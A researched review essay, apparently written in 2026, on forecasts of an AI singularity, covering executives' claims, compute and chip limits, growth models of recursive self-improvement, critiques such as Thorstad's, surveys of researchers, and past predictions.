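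80,000 Hours considers a related difficulty the best argument against its own forecast. Much skilled work takes months, depends on knowledge of an organisation and has no clear test of success. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can quickly tell a right answer from a wrong one, so progress on this kind of work may be slower. METR has found similar rates of improvement on the messier tasks in its collection, which counts against this argument, but even those tasks must be definite enough to score.

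Even if AI takes over AI research, we would still not know when the technologies people associate with a singularity would arrive. Cotra expects a large population of superhuman AI agents to invent things like molecular nanotechnology, or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light, within a year or two. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls it "quite plausible" that AI systems could quickly surpass human experts once they automate AI research, but objects that almost no one has estimated how hard the later inventions would be. Epoch proposes choosing one technology, assuming a certain number and quality of AI workers, and calculating how long they would need to build it. Epoch knows of only one public example, a design for solar power that an economy rich in robot labour could double in weeks.

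### Claims that the singularity has begun

Several technology executives said during 2026 that the singularity had already started. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reported in July that Altman had told a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC News explained this as a claim that AI had crossed the threshold at which it can improve itself, but Altman did not say that in the quoted words. In The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, he describes AI as advancing along an exponential curve without a single tipping point. This description is closest to the accelerating-change meaning of "singularity" and, like Kurzweil's "knee of the curve", gives no reason to place the singularity in July 2026 rather than five years earlier or later.

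Altman had also been more careful in writing. Shivam notes that Altman's 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* described a "larval version" of self-improvement and distinguished it from an AI system rewriting its own code without human help. Elon Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" in the same week as the podcast. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had said in May that humanity was only in the "foothills".

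Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most explicit claim in a lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in Bangkok on 17 October. "The singularity is here," he said, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*. Clark (2026) wrote of the singularity's "early stages" when he introduced the text of the lecture in *Import AI 477*. He later defined the singularity in *Import AI 480* as the period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of the results.

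Clark's example is the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. It had been open since 2008. A research system at the start-up Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, completed a proof on the third day of its run. A proof-checking program accepted every step, but people still had to understand the argument.

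This definition resembles Vinge's limit to prediction but is easier to meet. Clark requires only that discoveries arrive faster than people can absorb them, and no individual could keep up with the whole of science before AI either. *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (Report, 2026), which relays a Reuters account of the lecture, instead explains the singularity as AI development outpacing human control. The two definitions differ because mathematicians, for example, could fall years behind in reading machine-written proofs while people could still switch off the machines. By November, the looser sense had spread. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports a belief among Silicon Valley's leaders that AI now drives change faster than people can keep up.

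None of these statements shows that Good's intelligence explosion is under way. By Clark's account the singularity has begun, but his forecast implies that AI still lacks a crucial part of Good's explosion, the ability to improve itself without people. In May, he gave a 30% chance that an AI system would be able to train a more powerful successor with no human involvement by 2027, and about a 60% chance by the end of 2028. In October, NDTV reported that he now thought full self-improvement was more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, partly because of TasteVal.

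Critics mostly applied the older and stricter meanings. Shivam relays comments that researchers made to Business Insider. The computer scientist Stuart Russell doubted that even Altman believed AI had crossed the threshold, since Altman expected AI to be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. The philosopher Nick Bostrom saw the "first stirrings" of self-improvement, but noted that current systems cannot keep learning from experience after training. He added that people may be unable to tell from the inside when they have crossed into a singularity, like someone falling into a black hole. The difficulty of recognising an onset except in hindsight is a reason to distrust confident denials as well as confident announcements.

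In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus objected that Altman and Musk had not defined "singularity." He tried several definitions and found that the world met none of them. For example, people can still shut AI systems down, and the merger of humans and machines that Kurzweil expects has not happened. His complaint about their missing definition is fair. Clark later gave a definition, but it makes the claim much less dramatic.

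### Why onset may come soon or much later

The trends that support a near onset depend on inputs that have been multiplying every year. Suppose training the most advanced AI system costs $1 billion and the cost triples annually. The figures below compare that cost with world output of about $110 trillion.

| Years from the start | Cost of training | Share of present world output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 0.001% |
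| 2 | $9 billion | 0.01% |
| 4 | $81 billion | 0.07% |
| 6 | $729 billion | 0.7% |
| 8 | $6.6 trillion | 6% |
| 10 | $59 trillion | 54% |

The cost passes 1% of world output after a little over six years and would exceed all of it in less than eleven. These dates depend little on the precise figures. If the starting cost were ten times higher, or society were willing to spend only a tenth as much, each date would come 2.1 years earlier.

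Chips may run short before money does. 80,000 Hours reports that AI chips already take up around half of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the world's leading AI chips, so another doubling would use the rest. Growth would then depend on new factories and on lithography machines from a single manufacturer, ASML. If those machines allowed chip production to grow by only 20% a year from 2029, and chips became 30% more efficient each year, available computing power would grow by 56% a year, compared with three- to fivefold a year recently.

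Electricity and the supply of researchers also constrain AI progress. At current sales, AI chips would use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, so ten times as many chips would need 40% or more. Each improvement in algorithms tends to be harder to find than the last, so steady progress requires more and more researchers. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and there are too few talented people for many more tenfold increases.

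Slower growth in computing power could greatly delay an intelligence explosion. Suppose one needs 100 times today's computing power, a figure chosen only for illustration. If computing power tripled every year, reaching that level would take about four years. At 56% growth a year, it would take ten. If spending grew only as fast as the world economy, at 3% a year, and chips improved by 30% a year, it would take 16 years. If chips also stopped improving, it would take 156 years.

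Several forecasters expect such a slowdown to begin soon. The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and computing power. 80,000 Hours expects growth in computing power to slow after 2028, and notes that this agrees with the AI Futures Project's forecast and with a simple Epoch model of the delays in expanding supply. These are forecasts of slower growth in the inputs to AI, not of a halt in capability.

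These limits could also ease. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could afford two or three times the price. TSMC invested only $150 billion over five years, which is little compared with the trillions of dollars AI might earn. AI systems might also make up for the shortage of researchers. 80,000 Hours describes a race in which AI must become useful enough to pay for its next round of growth, or to contribute to research, before the present inputs run short. It expects the outcome to become clear between about 2028 and 2032.

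If AI loses that race, the hazard rate (the chance of onset in a given year if it hasn't already happened) should fall. The article very roughly assigns 40% to transformative AI within the next few years, 30% to a slower path that reaches it before 2036, and 30% to other outcomes, including decades without it. These figures assume no major pause, and the author admits they can shift by 25 percentage points from one day to the next.

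The argument for "soon or much later" is stronger if AI lacks scale than if it lacks an idea, such as a way for systems to keep learning from experience. More researchers and computing power make such an idea easier to find, so a slowdown in both would lower the chance of finding it each year. But discoveries do not arrive in proportion to spending. 80,000 Hours counts about one advance as fundamental as deep learning per decade, and such an advance could start an intelligence explosion long after the present boom had ended, using computers already bought.

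## Growth models: when self-improvement accelerates and when it slows down

AI systems could take over AI research without setting off an intelligence explosion. Each improvement makes the research workforce larger or better, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas, so the next improvement may take more work. Economists have studied the balance between these two effects in human research since the 1990s. Their equations also apply to AI if AI systems are substituted for the human researchers, and a small change in the balance can determine whether an explosion happens within a decade or never.

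### Deriving the growth law

The economist Charles Jones published the standard equation for the production of ideas in 1995. In the notation of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, it is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

For AI, A can stand for software efficiency, meaning how much work AI systems do with a given amount of computing power. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

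The exponent λ describes how much faster progress becomes with more research effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Its true value is probably lower, because researchers duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find as efficiency rises. If β is 0.5 and efficiency has quadrupled, the same number of researchers achieve half the percentage growth they did before.

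With a fixed number of human researchers, any β above zero makes growth slower than exponential, so steady growth needs a rising population.

If AI systems do all the research, the supply of labour no longer depends on births. It equals the computing power devoted to research, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, A. Putting L = CA into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

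While computing power stays constant, the factors multiplying the power of A combine into a constant, k. The equation then becomes the growth law dA/dt = kA^p, with a feedback exponent of p = 1 + λ − β.

Progress therefore accelerates when λ is larger than β, because the extra labour from each improvement outweighs the greater difficulty of the remaining ideas. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, p is 1.2. Swapping the two values gives a p of 0.8. Researchers often report the ratio λ/β instead, which they call "returns to research effort", or r. This ratio is above 1 exactly when p is.

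The derivation concerns efficiency, not intelligence. If an AI system becomes twice as efficient, it can run twice as many copies of itself, but the copies are no more intelligent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore describes the result as a labour explosion. It suggests treating the model as a kind of lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. How to measure intelligence, and therefore how to model its growth, remains an open problem.

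### How long forty doublings take

Under the growth law, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. When p is 1.2, each doubling is 13% shorter than the last, and when p is 0.8, each is 15% longer. The table shows the total time in years for forty doublings, which multiply a quantity by about a trillion, if the first doubling takes one year.

| Doublings completed | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
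|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 5 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 5.8 |
| 20 | 101 | 20 | 7.2 |
| 30 | 424 | 30 | 7.6 |
| 40 | 1,715 | 40 | 7.7 |

The fortieth doubling takes less than two days when p is 1.2 and 223 years when p is 0.8. In the right-hand column, the total time never exceeds 7.73 years, however many doublings follow, so the formula reaches infinity at that point.

The three cases reach a 32-fold improvement, or five doublings, within three years of one another, so a forecaster with noisy data could easily mistake one for another early on. Growth that must eventually slow down can also produce large gains for a long time. Even with p at 0.8, efficiency rises a thousandfold in 20 years.

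The exponent p sets the shape of the curve, and the constant k sets its timescale. If p is still 1.2 but the first doubling takes a century, every time in the right-hand column is a hundred times longer. The mathematical singularity is then about 770 years away, and the first ten doublings take about 580 years. Someone living through the second doubling would see growth of about 0.8% a year, which few people would recognise as the start of an explosion. An exponent above 1 is therefore compatible with a singularity many centuries from now, if research starts slowly enough.

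### Estimates of the exponent

Nobody has observed a period in which AI systems did all AI research, so researchers have to estimate the exponent from the history of human research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that when progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If effort has to grow quickly to keep efficiency improving at the same rate, ideas must be getting much harder to find, and r is low.

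Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this comparison in Forethought's 2025 work on a software intelligence explosion, measuring research effort by the number of human researchers. They concluded that AI software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which puts r above 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in the same year, had central estimates for r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research.

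*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) includes their figures. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the paper is not an independent check on Forethought's conclusion.

Converting these estimates of r into values of p also requires λ. If λ is 1, an r of 1.2 to 1.9 gives a p of 1.17 to 1.47. If λ is 0.5, p falls to between 1.08 and 1.24. If the first doubling takes one year, the forty doublings would take between 3.6 and 16 years across these cases.

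Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at the estimated levels after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would reach ten times today's within about a year and a half. This time depends heavily on the inputs. Under the growth law, if efficiency tripled in the first year and λ were 1, the tenfold speed-up would take about 2.2 years with r at 1.9, but about 5.4 years with r at 1.2.

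Plausible values of r span a wider range than the Epoch figures. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both efficiency and research effort have tripled each year, which gives an r of 1, but they list estimates of efficiency growth from threefold to tenfold a year. A study by Hans Gundlach and others, which covered only the initial stage of training, found growth of just 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. If effort triples each year, r is 2.1 with tenfold growth in efficiency, 0.8 with 2.5-fold growth and 0.4 with 1.5-fold growth.

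Efficiency is difficult to measure because researchers usually infer it from the improvement that growth in computing power can't explain. Companies were also buying more computers for experiments every year, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have depended on those purchases. If so, r would be lower in an explosion driven by software alone. On balance, the estimates suggest that r is a little above 1, but they don't rule out a value below 1.

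### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that the hypothesis requires implausible growth. He accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. But he denies that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was several orders of magnitude above ours. He argues that this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that its defenders have offered very little.

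Much of Thorstad's case rests on ideas becoming harder to find. The number of drugs approved by the US regulator per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than forty in the 1950s to fewer than one in the 2000s. Agricultural research spending in developed countries rose by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Research productivity in chip design fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so chip designers needed vastly more effort to keep Moore's law going. Thorstad adds that replacing the researchers with machines would not help, because the easy discoveries run out whoever makes them.

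The growth law already includes this effect, as β. What matters is whether β is larger than λ, and Thorstad's chip example suggests that it is smaller. If the number of transistors doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, while the research effort needed to sustain that pace doubled only about four times. That gives an r of around 5. If better chips had supplied the research labour in proportion to their power, progress in chips would have accelerated sharply despite the 18-fold fall in productivity. Chips did not supply that labour, and new factories would have taken years to build in any case. Still, the example shows that even a severe fall in research productivity is not enough to prevent an explosion.

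Thorstad's argument about performance is harder to answer. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues showing that exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. Thorstad also asks whether computers became 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, when the number of transistors on the best chips rose by that factor. If intelligence grows so much more slowly than computing power, exponential growth in intelligence would require faster-than-exponential growth in its inputs.

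Part of this pattern comes from the choice of scale. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic. Every additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure of performance that had grown exponentially, and METR's time horizon is now such a measure. But the horizon has grown about eightfold a year while effective computing power has grown about twelvefold, so even by this measure performance has grown more slowly than the inputs. The labour-explosion model avoids this objection because it needs only more AI researchers, not cleverer ones. But it has to assume that a very large number of equally clever researchers would keep finding new ideas.

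Thorstad is most persuasive when he examines specific arguments for an intelligence explosion. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by observing that Turing was only modestly better at design than an average person, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had found the easy ideas, so it can't show that large returns would continue through many rounds of improvement. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with skill in designing machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer.

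The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a more explicit model in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which the rate of improvement equals the design effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If effort is proportional to intelligence and recalcitrance is inversely proportional to it, the exponent is 2. With Bostrom's figures, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. He based his assumption of falling recalcitrance on Moore's law, supposing that designers had doubled the power of computers at regular intervals with roughly constant effort. Thorstad points out that the effort was far from constant.

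The criticism is correct. Since λ is at most 1 in the growth law, an exponent of 2 requires β to be zero or negative, which means that ideas never get harder to find. No estimate discussed above comes close to that, so Thorstad has a good case against the most extreme models of an explosion. His evidence on research productivity does not settle whether the exponent is above 1, and he wrote in late 2022, when there was much less data on AI itself. His remaining objections concern both physical limits on growth and bottlenecks (single obstacles that hold back an entire process).

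### Weak links

Thorstad takes his argument about bottlenecks from the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. The steps that nobody can speed up limit how much faster the whole process can become. If a researcher spends half their time programming and half on other work, instant programming can at most double their output. If the steps that nobody can speed up make up a tenth of the work, the whole process can become at most ten times faster.

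Cunningham and colleagues use the same idea to explain why AI progress might come in temporary spurts. Suppose that training an AI system costs $100, of which $90 goes on steps that AI researchers are good at improving and $10 on steps they can't improve. Making the $90 steps ten times cheaper cuts the total to $19. A second tenfold improvement cuts it to $10.90, and a third to $10.09. The feedback exponent may be well above 1 at first, but it falls as the fixed $10 becomes most of the total. Together, the three improvements make training just under ten times cheaper, which is a little over three of the forty doublings.

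If AI could improve steps that made up 99% of the cost, there would be room for between six and seven doublings, or ten at 99.9%. An explosion of forty doublings would therefore require AI systems to keep taking over the remaining steps. This is possible in principle. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and others in which an explosion overcomes such bottlenecks if automation of both software and hardware research advances fast enough, but they acknowledge that nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation.

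One experiment gives some idea of how soon AI systems run out of easy improvements. METR researchers, including Cunningham, had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off once they had spent a few thousand dollars on a run. People pay more at the start, about $2,500 in labour for each 1% gain in speed by METR's estimate, but their returns diminish much more slowly. If this pattern holds more widely, even a million copies of the same agent would soon stop finding improvements. However, the agents' results come from a single run on one task, and later systems may make more progress before levelling off.

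### Experiments and training runs

AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. A company that suddenly had a million AI researchers but no additional chips would have to ration experiments strictly.

Whether rationing would stop an explosion depends on how large useful experiments have to be. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not drive an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Bigger experiments may be needed because an idea that works in a small system can fail in a large one. But researchers can already make some predictions from very small systems, and AI researchers might learn to make better ones. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used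 companies' spending to estimate how easily researchers can substitute for computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

Gundlach's findings raise the possibility that better software is of little use without more computers, because new algorithms may help mainly when training runs are large. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability stops rising when computing power does, however good the algorithms become. They also give a reason to doubt this, which is that companies have looked for algorithms that work at large scale because they have been enlarging their training runs every year. AI researchers confined to a fixed set of computers would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do.

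Fixed delays, such as training time, slow a fast explosion far more than a slow one. The longest training runs currently take three months or more. If every doubling in the example required a new three-month run, then with an exponent of 1.2, progress would stop accelerating at the eleventh doubling, and all forty doublings would take 13 years instead of 7.7. If the first doubling took a century, this limit would make no difference, because even the fortieth would take more than five months.

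*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* includes a proof that such delays also prevent growth from reaching infinity in a finite time, however large the improvement in each cycle. Growth can still be faster than exponential, since each training run might bring more doublings than the last. Researchers might also shorten the delay by making training more efficient, or avoid part of it by improving an existing system instead of training a new one.

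### Is the feedback strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists coordinated by METR's Tom Cunningham, have tried to work out whether AI progress has already become self-sustaining. By this they mean that it would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. Their condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

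r × (extra research effort from better AI) × (better AI from extra efficiency) > 1

They measure AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. From past systems, they estimate that the third quantity is about 6.5, and they set r at 1. The second quantity must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

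The estimate of the actual gain starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when it was not clear that AI was making programmers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from recent Claude systems, which is about 9% a point, compounded over the 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have required a gain of more than ninefold.

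The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from the engineers' own impressions and because labour is only one input to research. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2% to 4% per point.

The threshold is just as uncertain. With r at 1.9, the top of the Epoch range, the required gain falls to about 8% per point, slightly less than the estimated 9%. With r at 0.8, it rises to 19%. The calculation suggests that the feedback loop is probably too weak at present, but someone who accepts both the engineers' reports and the highest estimate of r could conclude that progress is already self-sustaining.

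Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, when AI was of almost no use to researchers, so an average over 16 points may understate the gain from the latest few. In Anthropic's staff surveys, the reported productivity multiplier rose from 1.25 to four in seven months, during which the best score on the index would normally have risen by eight or nine points. Taken at face value, this is a gain of around 15% a point, right at the threshold. Such surveys are too unreliable to establish that anyone has crossed it, but they make it fairly clear that the loop is getting stronger.

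Crossing the threshold might not be obvious at the time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a single number, similar to the reproduction number of a disease, to compare the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress becomes harder. When this number is above 1, small improvements grow from one generation of AI to the next. The paper also explains why this self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible. In the example with p at 1.2, progress takes five doublings, or almost four years, to become twice as fast. Progress can also be rapid without self-amplification, for example when companies spend more on chips and researchers each year.

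Chan and colleagues agree that the productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold and are probably approaching it, but they concentrate on what would follow if AI systems automated all AI research. By their estimate, a single leading company's computers could then run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people that such companies employ now. Improvements in efficiency at the current rate would multiply that workforce by a hundred within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow by as much. They describe the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed. It is strong enough to show that an explosion is possible, which is all that their recommendation that governments require companies to report on the automation of their research depends on.

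Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not amount to a singularity. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow capabilities, which help AI systems improve algorithms, and broad capabilities, which matter to the rest of the economy. Their condition for acceleration depends only on the narrow ones. AI systems could therefore become very good at programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, while remaining mediocre at work whose results are slow or hard to judge. The researchers consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. But a narrow system might discover something that made the acceleration broad, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples.

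Progress could still accelerate if the software loop is too weak by itself, because software is not the only source of feedback. More capable AI earns money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. In the version of the model that includes these economic loops, their strength adds to that of the software loop, and the sum can exceed 1 even when neither does alone. The economic loops are slower, so the acceleration could begin many years later, once AI had spread far enough through the economy to help pay for and build its successors.

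## Surveys, past predictions and statistical priors

Growth models describe what could follow once AI systems take over AI research, but they do not predict when that will happen, so many forecasters ask experts. The experts' answers have moved much closer to the present since 2016, but they also shift by decades when the question changes slightly.

### What AI researchers expect

Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts runs the longest series of surveys, which polls researchers who have published at leading AI venues. The surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024, according to the project's *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

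The best-known question concerns "high-level machine intelligence". Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, define this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Other respondents estimated when full automation of labour would be reached, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

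| Survey | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues. The last row comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

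The two columns are between 56 and 104 years apart, even though a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so they should nearly agree. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Respondents to the second question had just considered four specific jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and had then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about these hard cases may have made full automation seem further away. Only respondents to the question about tasks were told to assume that science would continue undisturbed, which could also explain part of the gap.

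The forecasts also depend on the form in which people give them. In 2023, half the respondents estimated how likely a milestone was by given years, and the other half estimated the years by which it would reach given probabilities. For machines that can do every task, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's within 17. The date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

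Low response rates and missing groups are further reasons to doubt the survey results. For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, some of them from people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample. The answers were also more than 18 months old when published. Respondents answered two months before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose one-hour time horizon now looks short.

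The company researchers missing from the surveys may hold different views. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. The interviewees agreed that AI systems might come to improve themselves recursively but disagreed about when, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth. The views of people at AI companies deserve attention because they see unreleased systems. But many chose to work there because they already expected rapid progress, so a survey with more of them would not necessarily be more accurate.

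None of these dates is a forecast of an intelligence explosion. AI systems could automate AI research well before they can install wiring or perform surgery, and they could learn to do everything without setting off an explosion. AI Impacts therefore asked separately about the argument that if AI systems did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent in 2022 and 2023 gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. In 2016, half of respondents called it unlikely or quite unlikely, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Respondents to a related question in 2023 put the chance of a dramatic acceleration at 20% within two years of high-level machine intelligence and 80% within thirty.

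Forecasting specialists are more doubtful about an early speed-up. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that, within the next few years, as much progress would occur in two years as occurred from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments on other subjects, gave 8%. Their estimate rose to 18% for a scenario in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

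### The tail behind a median of 2050

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports what the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts predicted about artificial general intelligence between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The survey defined this as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

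The experts' dates apply only to the 80% of cases in which AGI arrives before 2100, so the overall probability for each date is 0.8 times the stated percentage. A headline such as "experts expect AGI by 2050" omits this condition.

| Date | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| By 2100 | 100% | 80% |
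| After 2100 or never | – | 20% |

On these figures, AGI is as likely to come by 2039 as to come after 2100 or never. If the overall chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% around 2057 rather than in 2050.

The table combines medians from separate questions, so it may not match the opinion of anyone on the panel. For example, one of three panelists might give AGI a 95% chance before 2100 and a median date of 2060 if it arrives, another 80% and 2040, and the third 50% and 2050. The group medians would be 80% and 2050, a combination none of them chose. Their average probability for "after 2100 or never" would be 25%, not the 20% implied by the median.

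AI Impacts' curves have a similar drawback. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each respondent's answers, then average the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement. A wide average curve can come from many uncertain respondents or from confident respondents who disagree.

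An individual's forecast avoids this problem. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance of AGI, meaning AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His median is much earlier than the panel's, but he leaves a quarter of the probability after 2045. He explains most of that quarter as "a residual uncertainty that maybe I'm fundamentally wrong about everything", which is a good reason for a long tail when forecasting an event without precedent.

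The panel's question is also odd because it asks what the panelists will agree on. A majority might take years to recognise a system that met the definition, or might accept one that did not. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises the institute's use of questions about what other panelists will say. A commenter on that post defends such questions, arguing that people answer more honestly when they don't have to state their own view.

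Some evidence suggests that the panel underestimates how fast AI will progress. The experts' median forecast for the longest time horizon any system would reach by the end of 2026, at an 80% success rate, was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. The experts gave a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, whereas a doubling every four months would produce one in 2027. But METR tests software tasks, and the panel's definition of AGI covers law, management and every other kind of desk work, so underestimating progress on METR's tasks doesn't imply an equally large error in the date for AGI.

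### Platforms, polls and definitions

Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction platform, expect AGI sooner. In late July 2026, they forecast "weakly general AI" for August 2028 and the first general AI system for October 2032, with more than 1,700 forecasters on each question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, found that forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing power also centred on the 2030s.

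80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds two faults with Metaculus's definition of AGI. The definition includes robotic skills, which may arrive later than AI that can do remote work or research. It also leaves out the ability to complete long projects or produce new scientific ideas, so a system could meet it without being able to automate research. Metaculus forecasters also seem unusually interested in AI. In 2022, 33 superforecasters using the same definition gave a median chance of only 25% that AGI would arrive by 2048. Their forecast shows how much opinion can differ on the same definition, but it is weak evidence of what they would think now because they made it before ChatGPT appeared.

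Cybernews polled 103 researchers in early October 2026, defining AGI as a system at least as good as a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% thought such a system already existed, 44% expected one within five years, and 4% thought nobody could build one. Yet 52% said AGI required a fundamental breakthrough. 26% thought AI that improves itself with little human help already existed, 21% expected it within two years, and 35% expected it to take between three and 25 years.

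The poll of 103 people shows that respondents disagree about dates partly because they disagree about what counts as AGI. Two researchers could agree about everything current systems can do, and one could still place AGI in 2025 and the other in 2050. A poll of this size can't establish what the profession thinks.

### How earlier predictions turned out

Forecasters have been publishing dates for human-level or superhuman machines since the 1960s. The oldest have expired, and several well-known ones are about to.

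| Forecaster | Year | Prediction | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine more likely than not in the twentieth century | Wrong |
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | Supercomputer with the processing power of a human brain by 2010 | Right on his estimate of the brain |
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | Robots with human intelligence common within 50 years | Open |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Singularity no earlier than 2005 and no later than 2030 | Open |
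| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029, singularity around 2045 | Open |

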